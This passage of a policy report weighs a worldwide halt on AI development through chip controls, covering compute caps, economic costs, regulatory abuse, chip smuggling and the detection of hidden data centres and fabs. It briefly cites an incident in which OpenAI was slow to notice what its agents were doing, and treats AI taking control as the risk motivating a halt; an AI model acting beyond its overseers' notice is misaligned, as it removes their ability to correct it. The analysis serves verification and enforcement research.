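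Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. That would be a far longer delay than any of Anthropic's current commitments would bring:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
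| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait before using new models for research | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates aren't fully independent, because Larsen and Dean published theirs through the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used that group's model. If the group is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, all four figures could be wrong. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, since the cap would hold back research continuously and the other measures would only interrupt it.

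The growing supply of chips would weaken a fixed cap. If the imaginary company cut capability research from 66% to 15% of its compute, the amount used for that research would fall by a factor of 4.4. But if the company's total compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has, that amount would return to its original level in about a year and a half. Governments could prevent this by lowering the cap each year, or combine the cap with a freeze on new data centres.

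A cap would also be easy to break, because a company could move its chips back to research almost immediately. The auditor would notice only if the company logged the change honestly or the checks were good enough to catch it.

Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the time to set up a lasting system, such as MIRI's treaty. They think rules would be quicker to write if companies had already tested the audits. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement with China.

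## The case against using chips to stop AI

Many opponents of a halt don't think AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He called such warnings irresponsible and unscientific. Huang thinks safety is mainly a job for engineers, and he wants officials to apply existing laws to AI companies before writing new ones. He suspects that the companies asking for regulation want to escape the laws they already face.

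Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. His forecast also stops at 2030, so Krueger, who expects superintelligence around 2031, could accept that forecast and still want a halt.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect people to stay in control, because organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that took its orders too literally would fail at the less important decisions. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

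OpenAI's July incident is a problem for this view because the company was slow to notice what its agents were doing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, takes the loss of control seriously but sees it as a reason to build better test environments rather than to pause development.

### The benefits that a halt would delay

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then account for nearly all improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be like stopping technology as a whole.

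This argument is about future AI, but some of the best-measured benefits so far have come from small, specialised models. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and the AI cut their reading workload by 44%, as Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which MIRI's draft treaty would have allowed without approval but a shutdown of all AI chips would have prevented.

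Software is different, because programmers benefit most from the largest general-purpose models. Under a ban on training, they could keep using today's models but would get no better ones. The effect on robotics is disputed. One commenter on the forum post expects economic growth to rise above 5% a year even if AI stops improving in 2027, as companies adapt existing models to robotics. The post's author replies that a shortage of chips would hold back robots too, because developers train them partly in computer simulations.

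A delay might also last much longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances quickly only because investors keep putting in more money. If a pause interrupted that investment, investors might not return, and progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

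Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that a halt to AI would become permanent. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, and future generations can decide to start again. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Her argument works better for a pause that keeps the factories than for Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry, because rebuilding the whole supply chain could take more than a decade and investors would have to believe that governments wouldn't close it again.

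A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the danger. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, which is as generous to wolajacy's side as possible. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives, and it would save more than that if it lowered the chance of human extinction by over

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

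This counts only people alive today. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, as Huang believes, even a short delay is a mistake. If the chance is 10% and a few years of safety research could halve it, the delay is easily worthwhile.

### What a halt would cost the economy

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. That is about 2% of annual US output, or roughly as much as the economy grows in a normal year. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy.

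If no new data centres were built, builders, electricity and money would become available for other projects. Predicting that the economy would stop growing without AI assumes that nothing else in it would change, which Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, calls partial equilibrium thinking. Furman made a similar point about his own figure, guessing that lower interest rates and cheaper electricity might have replaced about half of the growth that came from the AI boom. Many of the chips are also imports, so buying fewer of them would reduce American output by less than the fall in spending.

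The adjustment could still be painful. Electricians can move from data centres to housing projects, but AI chips have few other uses, and their owners may still owe money on them. In October 2025 the bank JPMorgan counted about $1.2 trillion of high-grade debt owed by companies tied to AI, more than American banks owed in the same market. It also found that 30 AI-linked companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Much of that value comes from other business, such as online shopping and office software, and would survive a halt.

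Share prices would probably fall as soon as governments announced even a temporary halt, because investors couldn't be sure that it would end on time. Even without a halt, chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Employment depends less on data centres than share prices do. The US Census Bureau counted about 500,000 data-centre jobs in 2023, many of them at sites that had little to do with AI. Building a data centre temporarily employs more people than running one, and a freeze on new sites would affect construction workers first.

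The cost would depend on what governments stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used just under a quarter of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If they used two-thirds of their share to make AI more capable, like the imaginary company in Larsen and Dean's proposal, a ban on this work would free about a sixth of all AI compute. Stopping frontier work at Google and Meta would free more. The companies could use the freed chips to serve more customers. Their main loss would be the profits that investors expect from better models, and they would order fewer new chips.

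Switching off every AI chip would also end the revenue from existing models and disrupt search, advertising, cloud computing and everyday consumer services. Dismantling the industry would add the loss of the factories and chips, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. MIRI's treaty would avoid most of these additional losses if inspectors could check the chips well enough to leave them on.

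American export controls are much milder than a worldwide halt, but they give some idea of what one could cost. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) puts the damage to Nvidia, ASML, Samsung and other chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. China also retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The controls mostly affected sales to one country, and the industry kept growing quickly, so a worldwide halt would cost chip companies far more. But if China had agreed to the halt, it would have less reason to retaliate.

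### Who would control the regulator?

A body that decides who may use large amounts of compute could abuse that power. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the US government's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A government that could switch off a company's chips would have much more power over it in such a dispute.

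Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to spread, because keeping dangerous abilities from becoming widely available would require governments to restrict open models, then approve each new release, and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop. They recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed those rules, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

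Strict rules could also benefit large companies. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading AI companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if most software relied on a few models, one flaw could expose all of it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the models closely enough to find such flaws.

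Leaving the industry alone wouldn't spread power widely either. Karpf doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, but also calls the present race among a handful of companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

The more discretion a regulator has, the more easily it could abuse its power. An official who grants licences can favour one company over another. A ban that applies to everyone leaves less room for favours, and a complete shutdown leaves the least, because nobody gets to use the chips. MIRI's draft falls in between. It would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each medium-sized training run, so neither country could quietly help its own companies, but together they could still shut out everyone else.

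Supporters also argue that controlling chips takes less surveillance than controlling software. Anyone can copy a model onto a hard drive, so a government would have to search people's computers to find every copy. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, governments would need only "fairly minimal monitoring" of a few key suppliers to stop the production of new AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post, defends a plan in which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are. The post complains that people in Silicon Valley tend to respond to ordinary regulation with speeches about world dictatorship.

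The comparison favours chip control as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. If a few were enough, governments would have to inspect small companies and perhaps homes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to happen as training gets cheaper, and warn that governments would then need increasingly draconian measures.

### Rules, liability and better defences

Most opponents would rather regulate what people do with AI or prepare for its misuse. Huddleston (2026) says in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that better solutions than shutting down innovation already exist.

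Governments can restrict a dangerous model or use without restricting the rest of AI. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that even President Trump, who generally opposes AI regulation, moved in the summer of 2026 to limit the release of frontier models because of the danger to cybersecurity. Rules on uses can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a law treating all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover both a program that rejects claims and one that only reads scanned forms.

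Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so lawmakers don't have to predict every danger. But victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Liability also can't cover the largest harms, since no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. To make a biological weapon, a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the terrorist had used AI. For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing at schools, hospitals and power companies. Programs that find software flaws faster than any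 person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them.

However, flaws must be fixed as well as found. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in important software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Attackers with similar models could exploit unrepaired flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and admit that the US government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work their approach needs.

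The Cato Institute wants defenders to have frontier models so that they can stay ahead of attackers. A halt would deny better models to defenders, but also to any attacker who obeyed it or couldn't get chips.

| Approach | What it can do that chip control can't | What chip control can do that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on models and uses | Stop a harmful use of a model that already exists, without affecting other uses | Prevent a company from training a dangerous model in the first place |
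| Liability | Compensate victims and give companies a reason to prevent harm that regulators didn't foresee | Work against a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for |
| Defences against misuse | Protect people from models that run on a few chips, and from attacks that don't involve AI | Limit how capable the attacker's AI becomes |

Governments could combine several of these policies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends compute thresholds alongside limits on who can use advanced models and how much. But some policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models because such models spread power and help defenders, but acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change their policies.

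### Disagreements about danger and about feasibility

Evidence could settle only some of these arguments. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that human extinction wouldn't be the end of everything valuable, because digital minds could outlive us. Its author would prefer humans and AI to live together peacefully but accepts the risk of losing the world we know for the sake of progress. Better inspections wouldn't persuade someone who holds this view, or anyone who thinks adults should be free to build what they like until it harms somebody.

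The size of the danger is a factual question that is very hard to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. Until then, they reject calculations like the one about a year's delay, because the probabilities rest on forecasters' personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a free society shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Krueger draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, since he doesn't think current tests can show that a system is safe.

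One objection is that chip controls may not work. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they can't work as well as nuclear controls, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match a leading model within months. Chatham House points to smuggling and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model despite American export controls.

These examples show that a country can keep up with fewer or older chips, but not that it could manage with almost none. DeepSeek's developers had more than 2,000 Nvidia chips, and their V3 training run was three times the size at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Export controls left China with many chips, whereas a worldwide halt would aim to bring every large cluster under inspection.

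Nuclear controls are an imperfect model. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon considers the treaty's history the main argument against copying it for AI. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. A similar result for AI might be good enough for someone who worries mainly about terrorists, but not for Krueger, who thinks a single superintelligent system could be a catastrophe whichever country built it.

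## Could governments find the existing AI chips?

A government can't monitor, switch off or remove a chip unless it knows where the chip is. Anyone who hid enough chips could train a model in secret while everyone else obeyed the rules.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Governments have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find any chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI takes less compute to train. The other two problems have crude solutions, since governments can cut the power to a monitored data centre if inspectors can't tell what it is doing, and close the chip factories if they can't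 track new chips, but neither solution works on hidden chips.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to find the existing ones once, when the agreement began.

### What researchers have found from public sources

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

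An owner's name doesn't reveal which building the chips are in. Epoch AI looks for the buildings separately, starting with news reports and satellite images (*Methodology*). The data centres it had identified held about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%.

Epoch AI was looking for the largest and most visible sites, so the other 85% aren't necessarily hidden. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the chips inside.

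Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the figure is probably in H100-equivalents. China's 1.12 million would be 5.5% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of computing power. Epoch AI's database already showed more than 15 million H100-equivalents when it launched in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit barely affects the total, since there were also about 20 million physical chips. The figure's age matters more, because the stock has since grown to around 50 million H100-equivalents.

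### What satellites can see

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the easiest way to tell it from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers at a small building is unusual.

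Smaller data centres look more ordinary. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only the type of air conditioner found in 43% of American commercial buildings.

The evidence that satellites can find sites down to 10 megawatts comes mainly from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to pick out data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

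Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and none of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the sample. If there were 30, the classifier could have found them all and still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. If it did so once in every thousand buildings, a search of a million buildings would give inspectors a thousand false leads.

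They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. With more effort, researchers might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods that they keep secret.

Sites that a government hides on purpose are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, since roughly that many have no known owner. This limit isn't very informative, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would need about as much power as Colossus 2.

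Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. They advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on searching for buildings. They also expect searching to get harder as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect cooling equipment and heat, not computation. A 10-megawatt site with chips like those at Colossus 2 already holds about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

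### Records, inspections and informants

A data centre's electricity consumption hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity companies could look for this pattern in their records, even if the building looked ordinary from above. But smelters, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

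There are also many legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group within months, but the second would take years. Getting electricity records also requires local companies to cooperate, which a state hiding chips would not allow.

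Heat images are more useful once inspectors know where a site is. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an infrared picture taken by the satellite company SatVu, in which the temperature of the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the centre were running. Governments could use such pictures between inspections to check that a data centre was still switched off. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country.

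Sales records are the best place to start, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and know who bought them. Investigators can trace the chips from the first buyer to later ones if each buyer kept honest records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends also questioning the suppliers of other data centre equipment. A secret site would need a lot of specialised equipment besides chips, so its orders might reveal it.

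Inspectors can settle doubts left by images and records. Baker and colleagues want them to visit suspected sites and check that declared data centres contain no hidden rooms. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

Whistleblowers may know about a site that has left no other trace. A large secret data centre would need builders, electricians and engineers, any one of whom could report it. Governments could encourage this with rewards and legal protection. This method also works less well for smaller sites, because they employ fewer people.

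The methods work better together. If three independent methods each had an even chance of finding a site, at least one would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

The real figure would probably be lower for a site a government was hiding. The government would try to defeat all three methods at once, so they would tend to fail together.

### Where sales records fail

Smuggling has already made many chips impossible to locate from their sales records alone. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at that time. Barnett points out that investigators may be unable to trace such chips through financial and supply-chain records, because the formal records don't exist.

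Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The rented chips are easier to find because they are in data centres whose operators have contracts and electricity bills.

One of Nvidia's own audits shows how hard it can be to find chips after a sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia looked for them in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

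Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if every chip was where it should have been, Nvidia at first failed to find more than a third of them, despite having its own sales records.

In another case that Grunewald describes, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling. A regulator who had compared the order with Thailand's capacity might have become suspicious much earlier.

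Mismatches between countries' customs records can reveal smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per chip, the difference would buy about 95,000 chips. The comparison doesn't show where in China the chips went.

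Criminal cases have exposed only part of the trade in smuggled chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four US federal cases since 2025, in which prosecutors say smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. American officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but in December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed it was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The scale of the shipments remained unknown even after his testimony (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026).

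Many smuggled chips are probably hidden only from the United States. Chinese companies use them in ordinary data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it wanted to. If China supported an agreement, it might find most of them quickly. But if it wanted to keep a secret reserve, the smuggled chips would be an obvious choice, since the United States has no reliable count of them.

### Location checks and the law

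Using timed signals to confirm a chip's position would make smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring such checks for exported AI chips. In early December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

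The US government has acted faster on rented chips. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licence applications should tell officials more about who uses American chips abroad, but they won't cover smuggled chips.

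Location checks would help more with future chips than with those already missing, because a chip can be located only if it responds to a signal. If it stops responding, the authorities learn that it has disappeared or broken down, but not where it is. A law on exports would also not cover the chips that stay in the United States, which has received most of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government would presumably want the same assurance about those chips.

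### Could governments find 99.9%?

Krueger expects governments to be able to locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project puts the share at 98.5%, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the group's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. That estimate leaves more than fifteen times as many chips unaccounted for as Krueger's.

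The predictions by Krueger and the AI Futures Project are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that only 15% of chips were in identified buildings. Epoch AI measured what a small research group could confirm from public sources, while the predictions are about what governments could find. A government can demand a company's records, search its buildings and punish its managers for lying.

The five American companies that own more than 70% of the world's AI compute know where their chips are, and the US government could order them to disclose the locations. If the Chinese government did the same with Chinese companies, the two governments could locate about three-quarters of the total without a search. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that investigators would find most of the rest using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

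The last 1% would be much harder to find. On Krueger's figure, up to 50,000 H100-equivalents could be missing today. That is about the number of chips that Nvidia couldn't find in its first audit of a single customer, Megaspeed. On the AI Futures Project's figure, 750,000 could be missing.

Governments might not know when they had reached 99.9%, because they would need an equally precise count of all the chips ever made. Epoch AI's total relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, since chip companies often don't publish exact sales. Production records at Nvidia and TSMC would be far more accurate, but some owners will have scrapped broken chips without recording it, so a few thousand missing chips wouldn't prove that anyone was cheating.

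The result would depend mostly on whether the governments were honest. Krueger's figure might be achievable if they all wanted to find every chip, but it is much less likely if one of them wants to keep some. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips when they expect a ban, and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Even an honest state has to convince its rivals that it is hiding nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this question out of their analysis.

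A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would be 3% of today's stock, but the estimate may assume a larger total, because Plan A would let the world's supply of compute keep growing.

### What the hidden chips could do

Suppose that 0.1% of the stock at the end of 2025, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, stayed hidden. If they ran for four months (10.4 million seconds) at 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, they could complete

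20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is eighty times the limit at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. With 0.1% of today's larger stock, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two hundred times the limit. With the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects to remain missing, it would be about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the highest proposed cap.

These totals assume that one owner has all the hidden chips and can make them work together. If the missing chips were spread among thousands of small companies and universities that had failed to declare them, no single owner could do much. A secret government reserve of 20,000 chips would be more dangerous than 50,000 spread among such owners, though better methods for training across scattered sites would reduce the difference.

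A secret project would also have far less compute than the leading companies have today. In four months, 50,000 H100-equivalents could do only about 4% as much training as Colossus 2. But the leading companies would have stopped during a halt, so the secret project could gradually overtake them.

The size of the site governments have to find depends on where they set the limit. The table below shows how many H100-equivalents, at 1 kilowatt each, could reach each limit in four months under the same assumptions.

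| Training limit | H100-equivalents needed | Power | Could governments find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 240 | 0.24 megawatts | Unlikely from outside, because it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,400 | 2.4 megawatts | Doubtful, since Clymer's classifier missed sites of about this size |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24,000 | 24 megawatts | Probably, unless a state hides it deliberately |
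| 10²⁷ FLOP | 240,000 | 240 megawatts | Very probably, even if a state tries to hide it |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, but would do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but a site that could break it is about a fortieth the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Governments would have to rely on sales records and informants. A higher limit doesn't solve the problem completely, because a cheat could spread a training run over two years and use a sixth as many chips.

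Hidden chips could also help someone break the rules without a large secret training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer who tests forbidden methods on a secret cluster and then uses them in a larger run on monitored chips. The monitored run could stay within its compute limit and still produce a more capable model than inspectors expected. If existing models could do the research, a secret cluster would need only enough chips to run one of them, and governments would have to find nearly every cluster in the world to prevent such research.

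## Could chip-making restart in secret or in a country that refuses to stop?

Even if governments found every existing AI chip, somebody could make more. A halt would last only as long as advanced chips remained hard to make outside the agreement. China has had to build its own supply since 2022, when the United States began to cut it off from the best chips and the machines that make them. Its progress is the best available evidence of how long that difficulty would last.

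### What makes an advanced fab hard to copy

The hardest machine to reproduce is ASML's. It fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 of them a second, and each droplet becomes a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections

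0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

of it remains. The machine therefore needs a very powerful light source and mirrors with almost no flaws.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source that it says contains 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its power as 15 watts and expects mass production to be three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 250 watts or more. If exposing the wafers were the only step that took time, production with a 15-watt source would be about seventeen times slower than with a 250-watt one. The optics may be even harder to copy. Chinese engineers have assembled a complete prototype machine, but they have yet to match the precision optics that Western companies supply, according to StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*.

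A fab also has to make the chips reliably. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the chips would work. With 99.99% success at each step, about 90% would. Engineers achieve these small improvements by processing many wafers and tracing the faults.

The share of chips that work, called the yield, also falls as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone processor would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI chip.

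Experienced staff are hard to replace. Former ASML engineers working under false names built China's prototype EUV lithography machine, partly from components of older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). *China EUV lithography prototype analysis* describes about 100 recent graduates who take components apart and reassemble them while cameras record their work.

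A fab also needs a continuing supply of photoresist and spare parts, as well as visits from the equipment makers' engineers. Without these, it could run on its stocks for a while, but its machines would gradually break down or lose precision.

### Why a fab is harder to hide than a data centre

A chip factory would be harder to hide than a small data centre. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container and can still do useful work, but even a small chip production line needs almost every kind of machine that a large one does, as well as filtered air, ultrapure water, dangerous gases and hundreds of skilled workers. Construction takes years and the first wafers take months, so inspectors would have a long time to notice the factory. Its processors would also need memory and packaging from other production lines.

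*If Anyone Builds It* describes the supply chain as fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support.

A state would find it easier to divert wafers from a fab that inspectors already know about. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Suppose that it secretly used 1,000 of them for AI chips:

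1. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 140.
2. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 35% of them would work. That is enough for roughly 25 chips per wafer.
3. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so a wafer supplies about 12 H100-equivalents.
4. In a year, the 1,000 wafers a month would supply about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

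A cluster of that size could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, six hundred times MIRI's limit. Making its chips would take less than 2% of SMIC's advanced capacity. The actual number of working chips would be lower because some would fail during packaging, and SMIC's yields are uncertain.

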